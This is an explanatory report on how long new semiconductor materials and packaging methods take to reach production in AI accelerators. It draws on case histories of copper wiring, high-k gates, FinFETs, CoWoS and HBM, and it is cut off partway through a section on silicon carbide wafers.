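# How long new semiconductor materials take to reach production in AI hardware, and how the date is forecast

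## The parts and materials of an AI accelerator, and when a new one counts as in production

An AI accelerator is a data-centre processor package built for training or running AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. It contains many chips, although buyers usually call the whole package a chip. Factories make the chips, or dies, on wafers, which are thin discs of crystal, usually silicon and 300 mm across. They then join several dies through layers of fine wiring and mount the assembly on a small board. Chipmakers and their suppliers have proposed new materials for almost every layer of this assembly, often announcing them years before any accelerator ships with them in volume.

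The adoption lag of a material is the time from its commercial availability, when any customer can order at least samples, to its production-scale use in accelerators. Forecasters of AI computing power need to know this lag because a better material adds nothing to supply until accelerators ship with it. Much of the current interest is in packaging, the work of joining the dies, which was scarcer than processor silicon in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took over 90% of that year's supply of high-bandwidth memory and of CoWoS, the packaging service of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, but only about 12% of advanced processor dies. It infers that memory and packaging were the main bottlenecks.

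### The package from top to bottom

Rubin, the Nvidia accelerator that began shipping in volume in autumn 2026, has a typical layout. Two processor dies sit at its centre. Nvidia says they contain 336 billion transistors and exchange data over a direct link. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) puts each die at around 800 mm², close to the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Engineers call that maximum area a reticle and use it as a unit of package size.

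Both dies are silicon, and so are the channels of their transistors, the short paths that carry current when a transistor switches on. Transistors have changed mostly in shape. TrendForce's *Advanced Packaging* (2026) describes the sequence. The industry replaced flat transistors with FinFETs, whose channel stands up like a fin, when it moved from the 28 nm to the 16 nm generation. At 2 nm, the gate, which switches the current, wraps all the way around the channel. For generations below 1 nm, developers already have a design called CFET, which stacks two transistors of opposite type. Accelerators are slightly behind this sequence. Those that Epoch AI counted for 2025 used 3 to 5 nm processes, and TSMC's 3 nm process is its last with fins, according to Semiconductor Engineering (2026).

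Replacing the silicon in the channel would be a larger step. Germanium and III–V compounds, such as gallium arsenide, let charge move faster than silicon. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2009 Edition* (ITRS), a joint plan by the chip industry's trade associations, used a III–V transistor as its example of a long development and put production in 2019.

Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the processor dies. Rubin has eight stacks, each with twelve memory dies and 36 GB of capacity, for a total of 288 GB. The memory dies are also made of silicon. Samsung is testing glass in HBM packaging, according to *台積電CoWoS遇天花板？* on the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網.

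Memory and processor both sit on an interposer, a thin layer of fine wiring that connects them. In CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), TSMC bonds the dies to a silicon interposer with micro-bumps (tiny beads of solder), then bonds the interposer to the board below. Intel's rival method, EMIB, replaces the full-size interposer with small silicon bridges buried in the board wherever two dies have to exchange data. TrendForce expects EMIB to cost less than CoWoS if yields (the share of parts started that come out working) are comparable. Glass and silicon carbide are the candidates to replace silicon in the interposer. Silicon carbide is a crystal that conducts heat better than silicon, and developers also propose using it as a heat-spreading layer.

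The board at the bottom is the package substrate, which carries power and signals to the circuit board. Its core is resin reinforced with glass fibre. Makers build up wiring layers on both faces of the core, separated by an insulating film, usually Ajinomoto build-up film (ABF). A glass core substrate has a sheet of glass instead of the resin core. Accelerator makers are still buying more of what substrate factories can already make. In November 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced agreements with the suppliers Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics for additional capacity at existing plants.

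"Glass" in a headline can therefore mean a new substrate core, a new interposer, or a carrier, which is a plate that some packaging lines use to support the work during processing and then remove. Announcements also often mention glass together with panel-level packaging, which replaces the round wafer with a large rectangular panel. A factory can adopt the panel without putting any glass in the finished product. DIGITIMES's *TGV技術仍存障礙 CoPoS技術商業化時程約需至2030年* (2026) found that some packaging firms and display makers were already producing on panels in July 2026. None of them was making glass interposers in volume, mainly because the technique for putting wiring through holes in the glass was immature.

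### Why packages are outgrowing their materials

Designers keep adding dies to each package, which requires larger interposers. SemiWiki describes interposers growing from 3.3 reticles to more than 14 by 2029. TSMC (2026) already makes packages of 5.5 reticles and plans one of 14 reticles for 2028, with room for about ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks. A year earlier, it planned 9.5 reticles and 12 or more stacks for 2027. *FOPLP leads production as CoPoS advances glass packaging* (Kuo, 2026) lists cost, warpage and packaging efficiency as growing problems for silicon interposers and ABF substrates.

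Heat warps a package and strains its solder joints because the silicon interposer expands less than the resin-based substrate under it. Silicon interposers expand by about 2.6 to 3 parts per million per degree Celsius, and resin-based substrates by about 13 to 20, according to 鉅亨網. The same article gives the area of 5.5 reticles as 4,719 mm², so a 14-reticle interposer would cover about 12,000 mm², or a square about 110 mm on a side. If the temperature rose by 100 °C, the resin under that square would expand 0.11 to 0.19 mm more than the silicon.

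Interposers can fill more of a square panel than of a round wafer because they are rectangular. Only three interposers 110 mm square fit on a 300 mm wafer, and they cover about half of it. A panel 310 mm square holds six interposers of about the same area if they measure 100 by 120 mm. In 聯合新聞網's *台積電攻CoPoS先進封裝 玻璃核心基板量產良率成關鍵*, Liu Pei-chen of the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research put the usable share at under 70% for round wafers and over 90% for panels. The gain on a real product depends on how well its dimensions divide into the panel's.

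The case for glass seems stronger in the substrate, where it would replace resin, than in the interposer, where it would replace silicon. Makers can tune its thermal expansion to 3 to 5 parts per million, close to silicon's, and it is much stiffer than resin, so a glass core should reduce warpage. But *Designing High-Performance and Thermally Feasible Multi-Chiplet Architectures enabled by Non-bendable Glass Interposer* (2025) reports that a glass interposer warps about ten times as much as a silicon one, which makes large glass interposers impractical, and that silicon conducts heat about 130 times better. Any replacement also has to match a mature process. TrendForce reports that TSMC told a 2026 conference that its 5.5-reticle packages consistently yield more than 98%.

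### The dates that announcements blur

A company that calls a new material ready may have any of eight events in mind.

| Milestone | What happens |
|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration | A developer shows a working part, often at a conference and usually made with development tools |
| Samples | The maker sends small numbers to chosen customers for evaluation |
| Commercial availability | Any customer can order the material or packaging service, at least as samples |
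| Process qualification | The maker's own tests approve the production tools and steps |
| Customer qualification | A customer tests the part and approves it for shipment |
| First production | The maker begins shipping approved parts in volume |
| Full ramp | Output reaches the capacity the line was designed for |
| Production-scale use | Data-centre accelerators ship with the material regularly and in volume |

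Sampling can come before or after process qualification. Under the ITRS definitions, the samples that mark a product's introduction number fewer than 1,000 and come from qualified production tools. But suppliers of newer materials also send out samples while their process is still changing. News that a company "is sampling" therefore does not show whether it has qualified its process.

Nvidia's Rubin platform shows how far apart the announcement and first production shipments of a whole product can be. When Nvidia presented it in Las Vegas in January 2026, all six of its chips were back from the factory and in the company's laboratories for testing, according to Wccftech. Samsung announced with its first-quarter results that it had begun volume sales of the HBM4 memory for Rubin. The first production shipments came in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's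 Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026). That was seven to ten months after the presentation. The interval varies even within one company and brand. On 16 November Nvidia introduced a separate Rubin chip for scientific simulation, which it expects to be available in 2028, more than a year after the announcement.

"Production" can refer to different stages. TSMC had advertised its A16 process for production in late 2026, but in spring 2026 Semiconductor Engineering found it listed under 2027 on the company's chart. Focus Taiwan reported that in May a TSMC vice president, B.Z. Tien, said A16 remained on track for production in the second half of 2026. The two dates may really conflict, one may not reflect a delay, or they may mark different stages. Epoch AI estimates that a factory finishes an accelerator's logic dies roughly 16 weeks before the accelerator ships, and that packaging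 takes place roughly 8 weeks before. A process that enters production late in one year will therefore tend to produce its first shipments in the next.

### What the industry's roadmap means by production

The ITRS tables covered the next 15 years and gave each technology a single production date. In the 2009 edition, a technology reaches production when a first company brings it to production and a second company follows, typically within three months. Production here means that the maker has approved its process and customers have approved the product for shipment, which can take them one to twelve months after they receive qualification samples. Toolmakers develop production tools 12 to 24 months before production and deliver the earliest versions, known as alpha tools, 24 to 36 months before.

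The condition about a second company became less strict over time. *Semiconductor Technology ITRS Roadmap*, a 2005 conference paper by Alan Allan of Intel, said without qualification that the second company follows within three months. By 2009 the roadmap's wording allowed for longer delays, and the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2011 Edition* called three months the ideal. Production announcements for multiple-gate transistors, the family that includes FinFETs, had come in 2011 instead of the roadmap date of 2015, and nobody yet knew how quickly other companies would follow, which was a new reason for caution.

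The condition fits accelerators poorly. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of advanced chip fabrication at about 90%, and CoWoS is TSMC's own method. On a strict reading, a material that only TSMC used could be in most of the world's accelerators without ever counting as in production. The definition's requirement for both qualifications is worth keeping because it excludes pilot lines and engineering samples.

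### The arithmetic of a ramp

Once customers have approved a part, output can rise very fast. The ITRS works through a chip of 140 mm², of which 430 fit on a 300 mm wafer, in a factory that can start 20,000 wafers a month. If 70% of the dies survive from wafer start to finished product, then at full capacity

430 × 20,000 × 0.70 ≈ 6 million units a month.

The ramp begins at 20 wafers a month, or about 6,000 units, and reaches full capacity in nine to twelve months. A thousandfold rise in that time means output doubles roughly once a month.

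This curve shows how long the last stage takes in a favourable case, where a new generation of chips is made on an established size of wafer and the factory can keep much of its equipment and experience. It does not cover cases where a new material requires different tools or a panel replaces the wafer.

The number of units also depends heavily on die size. Only about 65 dies of 800 mm² fit on a wafer, and each Rubin needs two good ones. With the same 20,000 wafers and assumed yield of 70%, the ITRS factory would make about 455,000 accelerators a month, a thirteenth of the figure for small chips. The South Korean news report *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026) relays Nvidia's statement of 1 December that it now ships over 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, or over 72,000 accelerators at 72 GPUs per rack. On these assumptions, their processor dies need only about 3,200 wafers a month.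 Nvidia calls this the fastest ramp in its history, but the number of units is only about 1% of the ITRS figure for small chips.

A fixed number of parts per month is therefore a bad test of whether a technology has reached production. The 2009 edition of the ITRS removed parts per month from its ramp chart because die sizes varied too much, although its glossary kept 10,000 parts a month as an approximate starting volume.

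### One technology, several lags

The 1-gigabit DRAM, a memory chip, shows how the choice of dates changes the measured lag. Its makers demonstrated it at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference in 1997. The ITRS gave 1999 as the year of introduction, when key customers would get engineering samples, and 2005 as the target for production. The lag is eight years from demonstration to production, six from samples to production, and two from demonstration to samples. The two-year figure could fairly be reported as the time the industry takes to get a demonstrated chip to customers.

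The delay between demonstrating a chip and selling it had a physical cause. Demonstration chips were often larger than the area a lithography machine could print at once, so their makers stitched them together from several exposures, a method feasible only for laboratory quantities. Such a chip could not go on sale at a sensible price until later manufacturing processes, with smaller features, had shrunk it. A working demonstration was therefore good evidence that the design functioned, but it was very little help in predicting when anyone could afford to manufacture it.

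Counting from the first research papers makes the interval longer still. In the ITRS model, the first conference papers on a new device appear up to about 12 years before a product, and papers on circuits that use the device appear up to about five years before. Commercial availability is a more useful starting point for the adoption lag because outsiders can usually observe it. It also excludes the years of research, which vary enormously and are over by the time a supplier has something to sell. The lag still includes the time needed afterwards to prepare tools and production lines, improve yield and complete customers' tests.

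### Two thresholds for production-scale use

The end of the lag also needs a definition, and this report uses two. The lower threshold is regular volume shipment in at least one data-centre accelerator, which is easy to observe because someone will take the product apart to examine it. The higher threshold is use in 10% of a year's new accelerators, across all makers. It suits forecasts of computing power better because a material used only in a niche product hardly changes the total.

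For packaging, the higher threshold was about 60,000 wafers in 2025, a tenth of the 580,000 to 625,000 CoWoS wafers that Epoch AI estimates for the year. The threshold rises as the market grows. Epoch AI estimates that capacity was 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, so a tenth of capacity rose from about 1,500 wafers a month to about 7,000. A new material could have doubled its output each year over that period and still lost share.

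The time between a material meeting the lower threshold and meeting the higher one depends on who adopts it. Nvidia's Rubin platform brought in nearly $20 billion of the company's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in its first quarter of production shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). That is over 18%, although it measures revenue, not units, and covers one company for one quarter. Similarly, the ITRS found that new transistor generations historically reached 20 to 30% of the whole industry's capacity within a year of first production. A material first used in Nvidia's main product would probably meet both thresholds within a year of each other, but one first used in a small maker's accelerator could meet the higher threshold years after the lower one.

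Volume production in another kind of chip meets neither. For example, display makers already package power-management and radio chips on 620 by 750 mm panels, according to TrendForce's analysis in 聯合新聞網's *台積電布局CoPoS集邦：面板廠及相關材料、設備商藉FOPLP卡位搶先機*. But for CoPoS, TSMC's panel-level packaging for AI chips, TrendForce expects suppliers to validate equipment and materials in 2026, with trial production in 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028.

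## How long past changes of material and packaging took

Leading AI accelerators now depend on six earlier changes to chips and their packages that are old enough to have a full history: copper wiring, strained silicon, high-k/metal gates, FinFET transistors, CoWoS and HBM. Engineers describing these changes usually count from the start of research to the first product in volume, which took ten years or more for most of the six. The adoption lag, which starts only at commercial availability, was shorter.

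### Gargini's rule

*The Gargini Roadmap for Semiconductors* (McLellan, 2017) reports a rule of thumb from a keynote speech by Paolo Gargini, who directed technology strategy at Intel and chaired the ITRS. Universities and laboratories research a new technology for about ten years, then chipmakers and toolmakers take about five more to raise the yield and bring it to market. The research phase is long partly because the makers of tools, materials and chips all have to settle on the same solution, so laboratories need time to try many and discard most. McLellan adds that trying to go faster is very expensive and usually fails. Gargini says that money can buy people and equipment but not more time, which companies can gain by starting early.

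His own examples took less than 15 years. Semiconductor Digest's *Look Now for Answers in the Next Decade*, which covers another of his keynotes, gives a looser figure of at least ten years. According to the article, research on strained silicon began in the early 1990s and production in 2003, while research on high-k/metal gates began in the mid-1990s and production in 2007, so each took about 11 years.

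The claim about money is hard to test because nobody develops the same technology twice on different budgets. A detailed history can at least show how long each stage of development took.

### High-k/metal gates, step by step

A transistor's gate controls the channel through an electric field, so a thin insulator has to separate the two. For almost 40 years that insulator was silicon dioxide. In *The High-k Solution*, Bohr, Chau and colleagues describe in unusual detail how their team at Intel replaced it. By 2003 manufacturers had thinned the silicon dioxide to 1.2 nm, about five atoms, and electrons were leaking through it by quantum tunnelling. The leakage was about 100 times worse than in chips from 2001.

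The gate's hold on the channel depends on the capacitance per unit of area,

C = kε₀ / t,

where t is the thickness of the insulator, ε₀ is a physical constant, and k, the dielectric constant, depends on the material. An insulator with twice the k can be twice as thick for the same capacitance, and tunnelling falls steeply as thickness increases. Silicon dioxide has a k of about 3.9. Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium-based transistors* (2008) cites an estimate that Intel's replacement, a derivative of hafnium oxide, has a k six to eight times as high.

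Intel's internal research ran from about 1996 to 2003. Other groups were searching too, and in 1997 two industry consortia funded a centre where researchers from 14 universities evaluated hundreds of combinations of insulator and gate. Intel's team tested a long list of oxides in simple capacitors. For the first two years all of them performed badly, because electric charge got stuck at the surface of the film. The engineers eventually traced this to their deposition methods, which left tiny gaps and pockets. Atomic layer deposition, which builds a film one layer of atoms at a time, fixed the problem, but nobody had used it to make this type of chip commercially.

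The team then built transistors, but they needed too much voltage to switch on, and current moved through them slowly. The silicon gate caused both problems because it bonded poorly with the new insulator and could not screen out vibrations that scattered the electrons below. A metal gate would solve both, but the two types of transistor on a chip needed different metals. In mid-2003 the team had working transistors of both types, built on a three-year-old manufacturing process. Intel announced the result that November and, according to Semiconductor Digest, named 2007 as the year of production.

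Research then gave way to development, which had a different set of problems. The engineers had to make both types of transistor on one wafer, at the much smaller dimensions of the 45 nm generation, with acceptable yield and reliability. They also had to decide when to deposit the metal. In the normal sequence the gate goes on first and then has to survive a very hot annealing step. Intel chose to add the metal afterwards, which many competitors considered too great a departure. The dates of the main steps were:

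| Step | Date | Time since the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Working transistors of both types | mid-2003 | about 7 years from the start of research |
| Decision to use them in the whole next generation of processors | late 2004 | about 1½ years |
| Working memory test chip with over a billion transistors | January 2006 | a little over 1 year |
| Working processors | January 2007 | 1 year |
| Product launch | November 2007 | 10 months |

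Research therefore took about seven years and industrial development a little over four. Development time was close to Gargini's five years, but research was faster than his ten. It helped that the new gate fitted into an existing factory. Intel's director of components research said in 2003 that the change mostly meant swapping one type of tool for another, and Bohr later put the added cost of a wafer at about 3%. Intel was also its own customer, so it did not have to persuade anyone else to buy the transistor. When production began, Intel was developing more than 15 chips that used it.

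In early 2008 an alliance led by IBM promised the technology for 2009, one generation after Intel. Texas Instruments also thought the technology would not suit high-volume, low-power chips until that generation. The Japanese chipmaker NEC already used the new insulator in some custom chips.

### Copper, strained silicon and FinFETs

Aluminium carried the signals between transistors until IBM replaced it with copper, which has about 40% less resistance. Copper atoms leak into silicon and ruin it, and IBM's *Copper interconnects* describes the fear that a few stray atoms would contaminate the tools of any factory that also made aluminium chips. According to Andricacos's *Copper On-Chip Interconnections*, IBM electroplated its first copper-wired wafers around the end of 1989 and chose plating for a planned product in 1991.

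Two years later the programme was close to ending. The researchers were trying to change the insulator at the same time as the metal, and the soft plastic they had picked was unreliable. IBM was also in financial trouble and was abandoning the type of chip the wiring was meant for. In 1994 the team went back to silicon dioxide as the insulator. Managers at the Burlington factory listed nine obstacles to production, and the team had six weeks to show it could deal with them. IBM announced the technology in September 1997 and shipped the first chips in mid-1998. Chip History's *IBM's development of copper interconnect for ICs* says the production ramp took three quarters of a year.

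Andricacos counts ten years in all for copper, four of them after the restart. The team spent some of the other six on an insulator it later dropped and lost some to a crisis in IBM's business. Steadier funding might have saved part of that time, so copper is mild evidence that money can shorten development.

Engineers make strained silicon by pulling its atoms apart or pushing them together by about 1%, so that charge moves through it faster. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Usage of strained silicon for high-speed transistors* dates the research to around 1992 and describes growing the channel on a layer of silicon-germanium. Intel put strain into production in late 2003, about 11 years later, without using that layer. Intel's *Strained Transistors* describes placing silicon-germanium at either end of the channel in one type of transistor and wrapping a high-stress film around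 the other type. Semiconductor Digest attributes the speed of this development to the reuse of existing materials and tools.

The idea, which dates from 1992, was therefore 11 years old by 2003, but the version that reached the market took less time. Fitzgerald of MIT, who worked on strained silicon, told the World Economic Forum (2015) that innovations of this kind take 10 to 15 years to move from universities to companies.

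The FinFET has the least certain starting date. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Full-scale use of FinFETs has started* credits its invention to Hisamoto of Hitachi and others. Intel worked early on with Chenming Hu's group at Berkeley, when, according to McLellan, everyone laughed at the idea. He also reports industry engineers' estimate that FinFETs and copper each took ten years to go from academic success to high-volume manufacturing, and suggests that the total from the start of research was perhaps 15 years. Intel announced production in 2011, at its 22 nm generation. TSMC kept flat transistors at that size and moved to FinFETs at 16 nm, as did Samsung.

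In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022), Chiang, a former head of research at TSMC, says Intel was always first with strained silicon, high-k gates and FinFETs, and TSMC adopted them in the following generation. TSMC makes most accelerators, so accelerators got them on TSMC's schedule.

Nvidia's P100, a 16 nm data-centre processor from 2016, came five years after Intel's first FinFETs. But Intel had developed those for its own processors, and Nvidia bought its chips from TSMC. TSMC was already promoting its 16 nm FinFET process in October 2013, in a joint announcement with the chip designer Xilinx (TSMC, 2013). Counted from then, the wait was about three years rather than five.

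### CoWoS: a working package without customers

Chiang returned to TSMC in 2009, after a first retirement, with a plan for what became CoWoS. Manufacturers had been making transistors smaller for decades, but the spacing of wires on circuit boards had hardly changed in 20 years and was still about 110 micrometres. The wires between a graphics processor and its memory were so wide that the two had to be placed far apart. Chiang estimated from simulations that this distance reduced speed by about 30% and used about 60% of the power. TSMC could make wires a thousand times finer on silicon, so a silicon interposer would allow the memory to be placed right beside the processor. TSMC could make the interposer's wiring with a manufacturing process three generations old.

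Chiang asked for 400 engineers and $100 million of equipment, and TSMC's chief executive, Morris Chang, agreed immediately. TSMC's chronicle of CoWoS lists a reliability study in 2011 and volume production of Xilinx's programmable chips in 2012. The 2013 announcement dates volume production of those chips to early 2013. By either date, TSMC took three to four years to go from approving the project to shipping a product.

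But the technology's only customer was Xilinx, which ordered 50 wafers a month. If each interposer measured about 800 mm², that was some 3,000 packages a month at most. Chiang says he became a joke in the company. Nvidia, whose problem he had set out to solve, admired the technology but declined to use it. One of its vice-presidents complained that TSMC wanted a 30% margin when ordinary packaging firms accepted 5%, and that those firms were more flexible about holding stock. Chiang later thought that risk mattered too, because a customer whose main product depended on an untried package could go out of business if the package failed.

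The price also ruled out most other buyers, because very few products in 2012 were expensive enough to absorb it. An executive at Qualcomm, then TSMC's biggest customer, told Chiang that he would pay one cent per square millimetre. Chiang's team calculated that CoWoS cost seven cents. For a 100 mm² phone processor, that is $7 when the customer would pay $1. TSMC then developed InFO, a cheaper package with lower performance, which helped it win Apple's business. At seven cents per square millimetre, the 1,200 mm² interposer that WikiChip lists for the P100 would have cost $84, which is little in a processor that sells for thousands of dollars.

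Missing features had little to do with the delay. TSMC (2012) announced a test design that joined a logic chip and memory in one CoWoS module, four years before accelerators used the combination. In February 2016 a senior Intel executive, Holt (2016), in *Moore's Law*, still called the cost of interposers in general "rather prohibitive for broad adoption". Nvidia adopted CoWoS for the P100 that year, and TSMC's chronicle also lists the industry's first AI accelerator based on a custom chip. Garrou (2016) reports that TSMC said it had 1,200 mm² interposers in production and was working towards 1,500 mm².

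By August 2019, customers had more than 60 CoWoS designs in production or development. Demand rose sharply after generative AI took off in late 2022, and a shortage began in 2023 that TrendForce was still reporting in November 2024. By the end of 2025, capacity had grown more than a thousandfold from Xilinx's 50 wafers a month.

Later versions of CoWoS spread much faster. CoWoS-L replaces the single large silicon interposer with small silicon bridges embedded in an organic one. TSMC was still developing it in 2022, according to that year's annual report, and reported that the first version entered production in 2024. Nvidia then reserved over 70% of the 2025 capacity for its Blackwell accelerators, and shipments were expected to pass two million units, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #CoWoS*. Based on those figures, CoWoS-L was probably used in a tenth of new accelerators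 within about a year of entering production. The original CoWoS had to wait for customers, but the largest buyer in the market had planned its main product around CoWoS-L.

### HBM: ready before its market

HBM depends on through-silicon vias, vertical connections that run through a chip and join it to the ones above and below. SK hynix, the South Korean memory maker, says it began working on them in 2009. *Advanced Packaging Memory Solutions Targeting High Performance Applications* (Tran, 2015) lists the company's first engineering samples of stacked memory as a two-chip stack in March 2010 and an eight-chip stack a year later. SK hynix released the first HBM in December 2013, the same year the standards body JEDEC published a specification for it.

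AMD was working on the same problem from the processor side. It had calculated that memory would take a growing share of a graphics card's power until performance stopped improving, around 2015 or 2016. Black (2016), in *The Road to the AMD "Fiji" GPU*, counts 8.5 years of development and more than 15 prototypes. Tech Design Forum's *Mounting Fiji* divides the work into first steps from 2007 to 2011, learning and building a supply chain from 2011 to 2014, and final product development. The team did not have a prototype that Black considered good enough to justify serious spending until 2012. The product went on sale about three years later, in June 2015.

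The difficulty was mostly in the supply chain, because chip factories, packaging firms and memory makers all had to take on work they had not done before. Black had expected the difficulty to be in the vias, the tiny solder bumps and the attachment of the dies. Once the supply chain was in place, the product came together quickly. The first sample was running games within 12 hours, and the team finished its initial checks in five days, a job that usually took three months.

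AMD's product was a graphics card for gamers, so it does not count as production-scale use in a data-centre accelerator. The P100, which carried four stacks of second-generation HBM in 2016, does count. HBM sales were still slow. SK hynix's head of HBM design recalls that colleagues in the mid-to-late 2010s described his department as off the beaten path, and that customers considered the memory unnecessarily fast and large. SK hynix says in another of its company histories that this changed in 2020. Company histories usually flatter the company, but these are believable about the slow years because SK hynix had no reason to invent poor sales.

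As with CoWoS, later generations were quicker. SK hynix introduced HBM3E in August 2023 and began mass production seven months later.

### The lags side by side

| Change | Work began | First volume product | Wider use | Start to production | Availability to AI accelerator | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper wiring | about 1988 | 1998 | 2000s | 10 years | – | Andricacos; IBM |
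| Strained silicon | about 1992 | 2003 | late 2000s | 11 years | – | Semiconductor History Museum of Japan; Semiconductor Digest |
| High-k/metal gates | about 1996 | 2007 | 2009 onwards (planned) | 11 years | – | Physics Today; Bohr and colleagues |
| FinFET | about 1996 (estimated) | 2011 | 2010s | 15 years | 5 years, or 3 from TSMC's offer | McLellan; Semiconductor History Museum of Japan |
| CoWoS | 2009 | 2012 | from 2023 | 3 years | 4 years | Computer History Museum; TSMC's chronicle |
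| HBM | 2009 | 2015 (released 2013) | from 2020 | 6 years | 3 years | SK hynix; Black |

The median time from the start of work to production is 10.5 years, with a range of 3 to 15. The median adoption lag is 4 years, with a range of 3 to 5. The median lag falls to 3 years if the lag for FinFETs is measured from when TSMC offered them instead of from Intel's first product.

A dash marks a change already established in ordinary processors before AI accelerators existed. For these changes, the nearest equivalent to an adoption lag is the time other companies took to follow the leading one. That was about two years for high-k gates, based on IBM's plans, and three to six years for strained silicon. Both are broadly in line with the adoption lags.

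These lags end at the lower of the two thresholds for production-scale use, regular shipment in at least one accelerator. It is harder to establish when CoWoS or HBM reached the higher threshold, more than 10% of a year's accelerators, because neither TSMC nor SK hynix gives shares in its history. The lags to that threshold were almost certainly shorter than 11 years for CoWoS and 7 for HBM, which are the lags to the years of strong demand. The whole market for accelerators took off in those years, and each technology could already have had a large share of a smaller market. Nvidia used CoWoS for its leading data-centre processors in 2016 and 2017, so CoWoS probably passed 10% well before the shortage.

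### How much weight six cases can bear

All three adoption lags end with the P100, Nvidia's first data-centre processor with CoWoS and HBM, which also had FinFETs. The lags therefore largely reflect one decision by one company, and if Nvidia had waited another two years, all three would have been two years longer. Even three independent cases would provide little information about the extremes. If a new technology is equally likely to rank in any position among them, it has a one in four chance of taking longer than the slowest.

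The starting dates are also uncertain. McLellan made the FinFET estimate with Gargini's 15 years in mind, so it isn't independent support for the rule. HBM took six years counting from SK hynix's start in 2009, or eight counting from AMD's in 2007. IBM says copper had eluded scientists for more than 30 years. Changing any one of these dates barely affects the median, but it can shift an individual entry by years.

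A more serious weakness is that the table includes only technologies that succeeded. *How HBM split the paths of Samsung, AMD and SK hynix* describes a rival to HBM, the Hybrid Memory Cube, as a market failure, largely because it never became a standard. Fully silicided gates were once a promising way to make metal gates, but nearly every company had given up on them by late 2006. Holt still listed germanium and III–V channels as future options in 2016, but accelerator channels still use neither pure germanium nor III–V compounds. The industry also planned 450 mm wafers, which never reached production.

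The median adoption lag of 4 years covers only the three technologies that accelerator makers adopted. Adding one that went on sale but was never adopted would raise the median only to 4.5 years. Adding three would leave half the cases with no end date, and the median could be anything above 5 years. The 4-year figure therefore estimates how long adoption takes if it happens, and doesn't measure how likely it is.

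When Intel led in transistors, new transistor materials reached accelerators an extra generation later because TSMC had to catch up. TSMC now supplies both the processor dies and the packaging for most leading accelerators, so a material that TSMC introduces first can reach them without that delay. A material that first appears at Intel or in a memory maker's products may still be delayed.

### Packaging compared with transistor materials

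Packaging changes have taken less time than changes inside the chip, measured from the start of work to the first volume product. CoWoS took three years and HBM took six, or eight by AMD's count, while the four changes inside the chip took 10 to 15. Most of the difference comes from the research phase. Intel began looking for a new gate insulator before anyone knew which material would work, whereas TSMC built its interposer from silicon, with wiring it had been making for years.

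The industrial phase took about as long for new packaging as for new materials. Copper took four years from its restart in 1994, and high-k gates took a little over four from the first working transistors. SK hynix needed about four years to release its first HBM, and AMD took three to get from its convincing prototype to a product on sale. All of these are slightly under Gargini's five years. Three to five years therefore seems a reasonable allowance for turning a working part into a manufactured one.

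CoWoS reached its first product sooner than high-k gates did, but high-k gates spread faster afterward. Intel moved them straight into its main processors and planned to have four factories making them within about a year. CoWoS had one small customer, and four years passed before an accelerator used it. A chipmaker that designs its own products can decide on its own to adopt a new transistor, but a company that sells packaging has to find a customer willing to take the risk and pay the price.

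Some new packages may take longer to reach production than CoWoS, which was a new arrangement of a familiar material. A glass core or a silicon carbide interposer also changes the material, so its developers may face both the long search that delayed high-k gates and the wait for customers that delayed CoWoS.

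## Growing and supplying new kinds of wafer

TSMC could develop CoWoS quickly partly because it already bought silicon wafers in bulk. A company that wants to make an interposer from another crystal has to first find a supplier that can grow the crystal wide enough, cut it flat enough and deliver it in quantity. Wafers of a new material usually start out small and expensive, and each larger diameter takes years to establish.

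Silicon carbide is the best-documented recent case. Its main market is power electronics, the chips that switch and convert high voltages in electric cars, solar plants and data-centre power supplies. Growers have moved from 150 mm to 200 mm wafers and have begun showing 300 mm ones. Since 2025, several have also promoted silicon carbide for accelerator packages.

### Why silicon carbide starts small and expensive

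Silicon wafers are cut from ingots more than a metre long, which makers pull out of molten silicon. At ordinary pressure silicon carbide turns to vapour before it melts, so growers use physical vapour transport. They heat silicon carbide powder in a closed crucible, and the vapour settles on a slightly cooler seed crystal and extends it. The process needs temperatures above 2,000 °C, according to 聯合新聞網's *日企首家！Resonac開發出12吋碳化矽基板 是否投資量產看需求*. Each new crystal, or boule, can be only a little wider than its seed, so growers reach larger diameters over several generations, cutting each new seed from the last boule.

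The boule also thickens slowly, so the cost of each furnace run is spread over only a few dozen wafers, which raises costs for everyone who makes silicon carbide devices. Stevenson's *300 mm SiC* gives figures from SICC, the Chinese company that showed the first 300 mm silicon carbide wafer in November 2024. SICC's boule was about 20 mm thick and could provide 25 to 35 wafers, each 0.5 mm thick. Without waste it would provide 40, so between an eighth and three-eighths of the crystal would be lost.

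Growers also struggle to keep the crystal free of flaws. Micropipes are hollow tubes through the boule that can ruin a power device. Dislocations are lines along which the rows of atoms are misaligned. Compound Semiconductor's *SICC shows first 300mm SiC wafer* (2024) reports SICC's claim that it had almost eliminated one type, threading screw dislocations, from its 200 mm wafers. The company said another type still needed work at 300 mm. It expected micropipes in the 300 mm wafers to fall below 0.2 per square centimetre, the level in its 200 mm wafers.

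At that density, a 300 mm wafer would have up to 141 micropipes. About one in twenty 25 mm² power chips would contain one, and the manufacturer could discard those chips. An interposer 100 mm on each side would contain up to 20, so a packaging firm would have to tolerate them.

TrendForce's *TSMC Eyes Breakthroughs in SiC Thermal Management* (2025) suggests that silicon carbide interposers can tolerate more defects than power devices can. Power Electronics News's *TSMC's SiC Substrate Strategy* (2025) agrees that electrical flaws matter less in interposers, but notes that micropipes, voids and dislocations also scatter the crystal vibrations that carry heat through silicon carbide. These defects also weaken the wafer and can spoil its surface during polishing. Nobody will know how many defects are acceptable until packaging customers have tested real parts.

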